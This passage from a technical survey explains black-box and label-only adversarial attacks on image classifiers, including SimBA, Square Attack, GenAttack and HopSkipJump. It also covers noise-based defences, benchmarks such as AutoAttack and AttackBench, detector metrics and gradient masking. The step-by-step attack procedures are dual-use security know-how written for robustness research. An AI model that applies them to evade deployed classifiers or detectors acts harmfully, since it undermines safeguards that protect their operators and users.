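An attacker can also try a change, check the score and keep the change if it helped. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents SimBA, an attack that does this in 20 lines of code. SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed list and adds a small step along it. If the correct class's probability falls, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it discards the direction. It stops when the label changes or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, and returns the modified image.

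SimBA uses each direction only once, and the directions are all at right angles, so the steps can't cancel or reinforce one another. After *T* accepted steps of length *s*, the change has an L2 length of *s*√*T*. Guo and colleagues used steps of length 0.2, so 100 accepted steps give a change of length 2, and 400 give a change of length 4.

Each direction in the simplest list changes one pixel value. Another version, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth wave patterns that spread over the whole image. On ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a step lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the wave patterns and 73% of the single pixel values. Using wave patterns cut the median number of queries from 944 to 582. SimBA-DCT also failed slightly more often, because some images can't be attacked with smooth patterns alone.

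Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, makes much bolder changes. The version for L-infinity budgets starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget *ε*, choosing at random. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the side length of a square from a fixed schedule.
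2. Place the square at a random position in the image.
3. For each colour channel, choose +*ε* or −*ε* at random and set the change throughout the square to that value.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and query the target.
5. Keep the new image if its margin is the lowest so far, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

The loop ends when the classifier first gives a wrong label or when it reaches the query limit. For a 224 by 224 image and a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares start at 50 pixels across and shrink to 3, much as a gradient-based attack might reduce its step size.

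Squares work well because convolutional networks apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, and a compact block of changed pixels covers more whole patches than the same number of pixels in any other arrangement. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50. When they scattered the changed pixels at random and gave each its own sign, the attack needed 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced that to 153, and using one sign per colour channel reduced it to 73. On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone changed the label for at least half the images.

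The L2 version of Square Attack needs a different update because all the pixels share one budget. It removes the change from one randomly chosen window and uses the freed budget in another.

Genetic attacks keep several candidate images at once. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a population of six and aimed for a chosen target class *t*. The first population consists of six copies of the original image, each with different random noise inside the budget. Each generation then goes as follows:

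1. Query the target with every candidate and compute its fitness, log *p<sub>t</sub>* − log(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*), which rises with the target class's probability.
2. Stop if the fittest candidate has the target label. Otherwise copy it unchanged into the next population.
3. Select two parents at random for each of the five remaining places, giving fitter candidates a higher chance.
4. Cross the parents by taking each pixel value of the child from one or the other at random.
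5. Mutate the child by adding noise to a few of its values, then clip it to the budget.

Copying the fittest candidate ensures that the best score never falls, and mutation lets the search reach images that no mixture of the parents would produce. The paper's crossover formula is flawed. It takes a value from the first parent with probability equal to that parent's fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitness, which favours the fitter parent only if both numbers are positive. Fitness stays negative until the target class has more than half the probability, and by then the attack has already succeeded. Anyone implementing the attack needs another weighting, such as the probabilities from the selection step.

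On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues computed the noise on a smaller grid, as ZOO does, and reduced the mutations whenever progress stalled. Together, these changes lowered the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081.

### Working from labels alone

Small changes to the original image seldom change its label, so label-only attacks start from an image that the target model already misclassifies, however different it looks. They then move this image closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

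The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image of random pixel values. Each round begins with a small random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a short step towards the original and queries the classifier again. The attacker discards any image that the classifier labels correctly.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. Over a short enough distance the boundary is almost flat, so about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the step. The steps towards the original also have to shrink as the image gets closer, and the attack ends when their length reaches zero. It returns the closest misclassified image it has found.

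On ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries. Its median squared change to the image was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack, which had full access to the network. But DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, found even smaller changes in about 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

The Boundary Attack makes little use of the steps it rejects. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them to estimate which way the boundary faces. To start an untargeted attack, HopSkipJump mixes random noise into the original image, increasing the amount until the label changes. A targeted attack starts from a real picture of the target class.

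A binary search then finds the boundary. The attacker queries the image halfway between the misclassified image and the original. This halfway image replaces the misclassified end of the search if its label is wrong, and the correct end otherwise. Each query halves the gap. For a CIFAR-10 image under the L2 norm, 18 queries are enough to reach the precision the attack requires.

From this point on the boundary, the attacker sends *B* copies of the image, each shifted a short distance *δ* in a random direction *u<sub>b</sub>*. A copy scores *φ<sub>b</sub>* = +1 if its label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The estimated direction is

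$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar{\phi})\, u_b$$

where *φ̄* is the average score. Shifts that lead to a wrong label tend to point away from the correct class's region, and the other shifts, which count negatively, tend to point into it. The sideways parts of the shifts mostly cancel. Subtracting the average helps when the starting point isn't exactly on the boundary. If 70 of 100 copies are misclassified, for example, the average is 0.4, so each of them counts 0.6 and each of the other 30 counts −1.4, and the two groups carry equal total weight.

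The attacker now steps along *v̂*, deeper into the misclassified region, and runs another binary search from there towards the original. Stepping away from the boundary brings the next image closer to the original. For example, suppose the boundary is flat, the original is 3 units below it, and the current image is on it, 4 units to the side. The two images are then 5 units apart. The first step is as long as that distance, so it moves the image 5 units straight up. The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary only 1.5 units to the side, at a distance of 3.35 from the original. The next round reduces this distance to 3.11, and no misclassified image is closer than 3.

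Later rounds use shorter steps and more copies, from 100 in the first round to 200 in the fourth. Every image the attack keeps is misclassified, so the attacker can stop at any time and use the latest one. Chen and colleagues compared the two label-only attacks after fixed numbers of queries. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original image for untargeted attacks.

| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
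|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

With the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, HopSkipJump needed little more than 1,000 queries to bring the median image within reach.

Ilyas and colleagues instead built a score from labels. They added random noise to an image many times and measured how robust the target label was to it. The attack worked on 90% of 100 ImageNet images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing directions without locating the decision boundary exactly. It tries two directions at the same distance from the original image, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better.

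### How many queries the attacks need

The next table lists results from the original papers. The experiments differ in the attack's goal, the network attacked and the change allowed to the image, so the results give only orders of magnitude, not a ranking of the attacks.

| Attack | Reply used | Goal and network | Limit on the change | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
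| ZOO | Scores | Untargeted, Inception v3 | None | 88.9% | At most 384,000 |
| NES | Scores | Targeted, Inception v3 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| GenAttack | Scores | Targeted, Inception v3 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 100% | Median 11,081 |
| SimBA | Scores | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | None | 98.6% | Mean 1,665 |
| Square Attack | Scores | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 100% | Mean 73, median 11 |
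| Boundary Attack | Label | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 ResNet | L-infinity, 8/255 | About 70% | 20,000 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 ResNet | L-infinity, 8/255 | About 70% | 1,000 |

The limit of 0.05 is nearly 13 levels out of 255, more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. A smaller limit would make all three attacks that used 0.05 harder. Results also depend on whether there is a limit at all. SimBA-DCT fooled ResNet-50 on 97.8% of images when Guo and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change, but on 87.3% when Andriushchenko and colleagues capped the change's L2 length at 5. With the same cap, it fooled Inception v3 on 64.5% of images.

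Alzantot and colleagues reported that GenAttack needs 25% fewer queries than NES, using a figure of 14,737 queries for NES. Compared with the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues published for NES, the saving is only 4%.

Label-only attacks start with a misclassified image, so they always succeed if a change of any size counts. Their success rates are therefore meaningful only with a limit on the change. Guo and colleagues list the Boundary Attack at 100% success with 123,407 queries and an average L2 change of 5.98. Brendel and colleagues used ten times as many queries to run the attack to the end.

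Score-based attacks still need far fewer queries than label-only attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that a powerful score-based attack needs dozens of queries and a label-only attack thousands, and it still lists Square Attack among the most efficient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also treats score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports a 100% success rate on ImageNet within 3,500 queries per image and claims to beat rival attacks by a wide margin. But the rivals had a limit of 10,000 queries, and most of the figures for how much they altered the images came from the rivals' own papers. Square Attack had already reached 100% on ResNet-50 in 2019, so on undefended networks the number of queries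 now distinguishes attacks better than the success rate does.

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) provide the shared code and settings needed to compare 29 query-based attacks fairly. They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet.

### Stopping at the boundary or using the whole budget

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that works, so they return images almost exactly on the boundary. The target might give such an image a probability of 0.49 for cat and 0.50 for dog. ZOO does the same when *κ* is zero, the setting its designers used. SimBA doesn't use a fixed perturbation budget. It takes small steps and stops at the first wrong label, so it also ends near the boundary.

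FGSM and MIM use the perturbation budget to raise the loss as much as they can. They don't stop when the label changes, so their images can end up deep inside the wrong class's region, where the classifier assigns the wrong label with high confidence.

Square Attack changes nearly every pixel value by the full *ε* from its first query, but it stops as soon as the label is wrong, when the image may be only just past the decision boundary. NES and GenAttack also stop at the first success. A detector that looks for uncertain predictions depends on how far past the boundary the image is, which can't be determined from the size of the change.

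An attacker who wants a confident mistake can keep querying after the label changes to lower the margin further. In ZOO, a larger *κ* has this effect. With *κ* = 2.3, the attack continues until the wrong class is ten times as probable as the correct one. Query counts usually record only the first wrong label, so they understate how many queries a confident mistake takes.

### Why random replies get in the way

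All these attacks compare the classifier's outputs for different versions of an image and assume that any difference in output comes from the change in the image. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, pointed out that a defender can break this assumption by adding a little random noise to each incoming image. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this noise neutralised most of eight leading query attacks and barely reduced the classifier's accuracy.

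Random variation in the measured loss makes gradient estimates inaccurate because the attack divides a small difference in loss by a small distance. If each loss that ZOO measures has a standard deviation of 0.01, dividing the difference between two losses by 2*h* = 0.0002 gives a slope with a standard deviation of about 71, which is too large to detect a true slope of 2. To reduce that standard deviation to 1, the attacker would have to average 5,000 estimates, at two queries each, for every pixel value.

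Probing further from the image, with *h* = 0.01, reduces the error to 0.71, but the loss may curve over the longer distance, and then the measured slope is no longer the slope at the image. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analysed this trade-off in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found that the strength of the defence depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probing changes, including against attackers who adapt to the noise. By this reasoning, the defence should hinder ZOO, which uses tiny probes, more than Square Attack, which changes whole blocks of pixels by up to 2*ε* at a time.

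Square Attack searches by keeping a new image only if its measured margin is the lowest so far. If one measurement is too low by chance, the attack can then reject images whose true margin is lower than that of the image it kept. A genetic attack can promote the wrong candidate for the same reason.

An attacker can counter a defence's randomness by averaging several replies, but this takes more queries. Alzantot and colleagues used GenAttack against a defence that randomly drops half the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. They queried each candidate image 32 times and averaged the fitness. The attack succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, with a median of about 188,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.15. Without the defence, it had succeeded on 96.5%, with a median of 804 queries and a budget of 0.05. The defence also cut accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40% unless the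 network was retrained.

Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to be less affected by randomness. That is plausible for images far from the boundary, where a little noise seldom changes the label. But the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump mostly query images close to the boundary, where it often does. Label-only attacks have a clearer advantage when only the scores are random. If a defender multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number, the probabilities change with every query, but the largest logit remains the largest, so the label doesn't change.

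A Bayesian neural network that draws new weights for every query also gives random replies, even if its owner only wanted to measure uncertainty. Averaging over several sets of weights reduces the random variation by a factor of the square root of the number of sets, so an average over 100 sets varies a tenth as much as a single draw. If the owner draws the weights once and reuses them, the attacker always gets the same reply for the same image.

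## How attack success rates are compared

A 90% success rate means little unless the reader knows which images the researchers counted, how large a change they allowed and how long the attack ran. If the classifier has a detector, the reader also needs to know how many of the successful images it flagged.

### Counting successes

Suppose a classifier labels *C* of *N* test images correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel *F* of those *C* images within the perturbation budget. The two standard measures are

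$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{F}{C}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{C-F}{N}$$

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. According to Croce and Hein, Carmon2019 correctly labels 8,969 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images before an attack and 5,953 after AutoAttack. The attack fools the model on 3,016 of the 8,969 images, so the success rate is 33.6% and robust accuracy is 59.53%.

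Some researchers divide by all the test images instead. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts an image that the classifier already gets wrong as a success that needed no change. The success rate is then one minus the robust accuracy, or 40.5% for the same attack on the same model. Carlini and colleagues mention a third convention, in which any change in the classifier's label counts as a success, even if its original label was wrong.

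Targeted attacks add another ambiguity. Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that the attacker succeeds only if the classifier outputs the chosen label, but the system's designer may count any wrong label as a failure.

### Settings that change the result

The attack budget can matter more than the choice of attack. Croce and Hein tested JEM-0, a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 92.8% of clean images correctly. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 42.55% at a budget of 4/255 and to 6.36% at 8/255, so doubling the budget raised the success rate from 54% to 93%. Results in different norms aren't comparable. One research group trained one CIFAR-10 model to resist L-infinity changes and another to resist L2 changes. AutoAttack reduced the first model's accuracy to 49.25% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and the second's to 69.24% at an L2 budget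 of 0.5. The higher number doesn't make the second model more robust, because the two models faced different sets of changes.

An attack that stops too early understates the classifier's weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. They also suggest at least ten random starting points. When each pixel can change by at most 8/255, they expect gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, while gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20 times as many queries as HopSkipJump to fool the same share of CIFAR-10 images, so the two can look equally successful or very different depending on the query limit.

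The loss function matters because rounding can erase the cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) to avoid this:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 40 for the correct class and 20 and 10 for two others, the DLR is −20/30, or −0.67. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the DLR unchanged, so scaling up a network's logits doesn't shrink the gradient. The DLR is positive only when the predicted label is wrong.

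Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy of one defended CIFAR-10 model from 90.25% to 71.40% with the cross-entropy loss and to 49.40% with the DLR loss. The DLR run also had five random restarts, which may explain a little of the difference. When Croce and Hein aimed the DLR attack at nine wrong classes in turn and counted an image as misclassified if any attempt succeeded, accuracy fell to 37.54%. Trying several targets strengthened the attack in 35 of 36 such comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10) and ImageNet, though usually not on MNIST. Carlini and colleagues suggest this is because many untargeted attacks lower the correct class's score, while targeted attacks raise a particular wrong class's score, which moves the image in a different direction.

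### Why one budget is not enough

Suppose two attacks each look for the smallest change that fools a classifier on five images. Attack P needs changes of 1, 2, 3, 12 and 14 levels, and attack Q needs 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8. With a budget of four levels, P succeeds on three images and Q on none. With a budget of eight, P succeeds on three and Q on all five. P has the smaller median change, at 3 levels compared with 7 for Q. Only a curve of success rate against the budget *ε* shows the whole comparison.

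An attack that minimises distance gives this curve in a single run, because researchers can count how many of the distances fall below each budget. A fixed-budget attack such as MIM gives one point per run, so researchers have to repeat it at several budgets or search for the smallest budget that works on each image.

Wu and colleagues plotted the success rate of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 against L2 distance and found that the curves for MIM and the basic iterative method cross near a success rate of 100%. MIM does better at distances below the crossing and the basic iterative method does better above it, so two careful studies could rank them in opposite orders if they used different distances. Wu and colleagues propose comparing the areas under the curves over a stated range of distances. The ranking still depends on the range, but readers know which range was used. Comparisons of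 query attacks must also include the number of queries as a third axis, unless the researchers fix the distance or the success rate.

Plotting success rate against budget also reveals faulty attacks. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't do worse with it. FGSM's success rate falls at large budgets because it uses the whole budget in one step. Carlini and colleagues note that in the L-infinity norm, a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough to turn any image solid grey. No classifier can do better than guess on such images, so if a paper reports accuracy above chance at that budget, its attack has failed.

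### Equal effort, and the worst case for each image

Comparing attacks fairly means giving each one the same number of passes through the network, rather than the same number of steps, or at least reporting how many passes each one used.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image to measure a model's robustness, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Using only the attack with the highest average success rate can overstate robustness, because different attacks may fool different images. If one attack fools images 1 to 60 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 80, their success rates are 60% and 50%, but together they fool 80%.

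Small differences may be due to the choice of test images. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* images, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a success rate of 50% measured on 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is about three percentage points either way. If two attacks are tested on the same images, a paired comparison is more sensitive because it relies only on the images where one attack succeeded and the other failed. Randomised defences also require repeated runs. These intervals do not account for the possibility that a better attack exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate of true robust accuracy.

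### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without tuning anything. It has four parts:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest successful change, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
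4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2*ε* and checks its progress at set iterations, the first after 22% of the total. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the step size has stayed the same and the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

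AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of its component attacks succeeds. The table shows the robust accuracy of three defended CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each model is named after the first author and year of the paper that proposed it.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
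| Carmon2019 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Wang2019 | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Pang2020 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

On Carmon2019, the combination fools hardly any more images than its strongest single attack. On Wang2019, its success rate is nearly two percentage points higher than that of FAB alone. Two of the attacks fool Pang2020 on every image, but a researcher who tested it only with the cross-entropy attack would have concluded that it was almost immune.

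Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the exception, the original evaluation used PGD with 200 steps from each of 180 starting points, or 36,000 steps per image, and gave a robust accuracy only 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. AutoAttack takes at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image.

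Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test of robustness. Croce and colleagues run it on every model on the RobustBench leaderboard, but they also invite attacks tailored to particular defences, especially when AutoAttack issues a warning that it may have overestimated robustness. AutoAttack also does not account for detectors, so its results can't show how many of its adversarial images would get past one.

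### How AttackBench ranks attacks

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks, whereas AutoAttack is used to evaluate models. They tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their software counts the passes, and once an attack reaches the limit, the software returns only correct predictions and zero gradients. It keeps the best adversarial example found by then. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, the software searches for the smallest budget that works on each image, and the passes used in this search count toward the same limit.

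The ranking compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which has the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image. Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against *ε* and calculate the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They stop at *ε*<sub>0</sub>, where the imaginary attack fools the model on every image. If *ρ* is the clean accuracy, *A* the attack's area and *A*\* the imaginary attack's area, the score is

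$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

For example, with a clean accuracy of 0.9 and an *ε*<sub>0</sub> of 20 levels, an attack that never worked would have an area of 18. If the imaginary attack's area is 6 and the real attack's is 8, the real attack's score is (18 − 8)/(18 − 6) = 10/12, or 83%. The final ranking uses each attack's average score over the models.

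In the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6%, untargeted Auto-PGD 97.5%, the basic iterative method 94.6% and FGSM 62.9%. With no limit on distance, FGSM fooled the models on 97.6% of images and Auto-PGD on 100%, so comparing success rates alone would have missed most of the difference between them. No attack scored 100%, which supports combining several.

Software mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. For L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, one library's Auto-PGD, which used the DLR loss by default, scored 97%, while the original code, which used the cross-entropy loss, scored 39.1%. In another library, five random starts used up the passes too quickly, and Auto-PGD's score on CIFAR-10 for the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) fell from 90.9% to about 26%.

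The imaginary attack is only as good as the attacks in the pool, so if they all fail on an image for the same reason, such as gradient masking, the failure doesn't lower any attack's score. The pool contains no gradient-free attacks. It also excludes MIM, so the results for the basic iterative method and Auto-PGD are the closest available indication of how MIM would score.

### Adding a detector

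*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so few of these attacks would work in practice. To test this argument, researchers need to measure the detector as well as the classifier.

A detector here gives each image a score that measures the classifier's uncertainty, and flags images that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Malinin and Gales reverse the meaning of "positive", using it for an accepted image.

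The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUROC of 0.2 means the clean image has the higher score 80% of the time, so the classifier is typically more certain about adversarial images than about clean ones. Flagging the most certain images instead would raise the AUROC for that attack from 0.2 to 0.8. But it would miss attacks that leave the classifier uncertain, and an attacker who knew the rule could aim for the level of certainty typical of clean images.

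The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including rates that no operator would accept. If 100 of 100,000 incoming images are adversarial, even a 5% false positive rate produces 4,995 false alarms, about 50 for each adversarial image.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a 5% false positive rate. Suppose 6% of clean images are blurred or ambiguous and score higher than every adversarial image, while the other 94% score lower than every adversarial image. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags only 5% of clean images is above every adversarial score, so the detector catches no attacks. The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. If the clean and adversarial scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 57% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate.

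The operator has to set the threshold on one group of clean images and use it on others, so the actual false positive rate will differ a little from the target. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) aimed for 5% using 5,000 clean images and measured 5.58% on another 5,000 (95% interval 4.98% to 6.25%). Their detector uses inconsistencies between a network's layers, but the same procedure works for any detection score.

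### Successes that the detector misses

To succeed against a classifier with a detector, an attack has to change the predicted label and avoid detection. The undetected success rate is the share of attacked images that do both when the detector's false positive rate is fixed. Malinin and Gales proposed this measure, which they called the "joint success rate", because an ordinary ROC curve doesn't count it in the system's favor when an attack fails to change the label.

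Suppose two attacks each start from the same 1,000 correctly classified images, and the detector's false positive rate is 5%.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the classifier | 950 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged by the detector | 900 | 210 |
| Fooled and not flagged | 50 | 490 |
| Attack success rate | 95% | 70% |
| Undetected success rate | 5% | 49% |

Attack A has the higher success rate, but B gets nearly ten times as many misclassified images past the detector. This could happen if A stopped just past the decision boundary and B went well beyond it. All of these rates are fractions of the full 1,000 images. Dividing by the number of successful images instead would give 5.3% for A and 70% for B, but those figures measure how often successful images evade detection and leave out how often the attack works.

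Malinin and Gales report the joint success rate at the threshold where it equals the share of clean images wrongly flagged. That threshold differs from attack to attack, and an operator can't choose it without knowing the attack in advance. A fixed false positive rate avoids both problems. Yun and colleagues report one minus the undetected success rate, which they call the system's robust accuracy. This measure counts every flagged image as a success for the defence, so it can be high simply because the detector flags many images. Under one attack designed to evade their detector, it rose from 33.70% at a false positive rate of 5% to 80.77% at 50%, where the system would reject half of all clean images.

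### Average selective accuracy

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) use a different measure of the classifier and detector combined, called average selective accuracy. They mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images, reject the most uncertain ones and calculate the classifier's accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for rejection rates from 0% to 99% and average the accuracies.

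Suppose half the images are attacked, and the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong. Accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images are rejected. If it rises in a straight line, it averages 75% over the first half and 100% over the second, or 87.5% overall. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero by the halfway point and averages 12.5% overall. Rejecting at random averages 50%.

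Feng and colleagues give the limits as 12.5% and 87.5%, which would be correct only if accuracy on the accepted images followed a straight line. If 50 of 100 images are labelled correctly, rejecting 25 attacked ones leaves 50 correct among 75, which is 66.7%, while a straight line would give 75%. Averaging the actual curves gives limits of about 15.3% and 84.7%. Their own results fit these limits better. In a related test, they altered images from a different dataset to make three CIFAR-10 networks very certain about them, and the networks scored between 15.24% and 15.33%.

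Both pairs of limits apply only if every attack succeeds. An attacked image that the classifier still labels correctly counts as a correct answer, so a weak attack raises the score even if the detector does nothing. One of Feng and colleagues' Bayesian networks scored 85.16% on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, which is further from perfect than it looks because the network still labelled 43.85% of the attacked images correctly, along with 93.48% of the clean ones. Rejecting images at random would have scored about 68.7%, and rejecting every mislabelled image first would have scored about 94.5%.

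## Why gradient-free attacks succeed, and when they beat gradient-based ones

Gradient-free attacks work because an attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. On ordinary classifiers, they can't do much better than iterative gradient-based attacks, which already succeed on almost every image. When a gradient-free attack does do better, usually either the network's gradients are faulty or the gradient-based attack was poorly run, and it can take some work to find out which.

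### A rough direction is enough

Suppose an attacker measures the slope of the loss along *n* random directions in an image with *d* values. The measurements reveal only the part of the gradient that lies within those *n* directions. On average this part holds a share *n*/*d* of the gradient's squared length, so the angle *θ* between the estimate and the true gradient typically satisfies

$$\cos\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

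The cosine is 1 when the estimate points in the same direction as the gradient and 0 when the two are at right angles. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, 100 directions give a cosine of 0.18, or an angle of about 80 degrees. NES uses a slightly different calculation, adding up directions weighted by their slopes, but the cosine is almost identical because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. At two queries per direction, the estimate takes 200 queries, compared with 6,144 for measuring every value separately.

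Even a short step along an estimate this poor increases the loss, by 18% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. If the correct class leads by 6 in the logits and each step along the true gradient cuts that lead by 0.5, an attacker using the true gradient reaches the decision boundary in 12 steps. Using the estimate takes about 67 steps, assuming the slope stays constant.

Each new estimate also has its own random error, so the sideways movements mostly cancel as progress along the gradient adds up. After 100 steps of equal length, the image has moved about 18 step lengths along the gradient and 10 sideways. The cosine between the total change and the gradient is then 0.88.

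With an L-infinity budget, the attacker needs only the sign of each derivative. If the derivatives are all about the same size, an estimate with a cosine of 0.18 gets 57.3% of the signs right. That is little better than chance, but the small advantage adds up over 3,072 derivatives. In the linear model with weights of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, FGSM changed the total by 0.96 and random noise typically changed it by 0.017. Signs that are right 57.3% of the time change it by 0.14, about eight times as much as the noise.

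Square Attack and other searches that don't estimate a gradient also work because many different changes to an image lower the margin a little, and the decision boundary of an undefended network is close enough for these small reductions to reach it. This doesn't give them an advantage over an attacker who has the weights and can compute the exact gradient in a single backward pass.

### When the gradient disappears

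Gradient masking removes the advantage of an attacker who uses gradients by making the gradient zero, noisy or misleading. A defender can do this on purpose, for instance by adding a processing step that has no useful derivative. Random weights make the gradient noisy, and a jagged loss makes it misleading. Rounding can unintentionally make it exactly zero.

A network might give a picture of a cat logits of 130 for cat, 10 for dog and 4 for fox. Software usually computes softmax by first subtracting the largest logit from all of them, which prevents overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exponential for cat is then *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1, and for dog it is *e*<sup>−120</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>−53</sup>. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−45</sup>, so the computer rounds the exponentials for dog and fox to zero, and the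 probabilities are exactly 1, 0 and 0.

Every term of the cross-entropy gradient has either *p<sub>y</sub>* − 1 or a wrong class's probability as a factor. All these factors are now zero, so the derivative with respect to every pixel is exactly zero. The table shows how the gradient deteriorates as the gap between two logits grows.

| Logit gap | Stored probability, correct class | Stored probability, other class | Cross-entropy gradient |
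|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | Complete |
| 20 | 1 | 0.000000002 | Only the part that raises the other logit |
| 120 | 1 | 0 | Zero |

With a gap of 120, the gradient is zero, so FGSM adds *ε* times the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original image. The basic iterative method does the same at every step. PGD starts from a random point, but it stays there unless the random change shrinks the gap enough to make the gradient nonzero.

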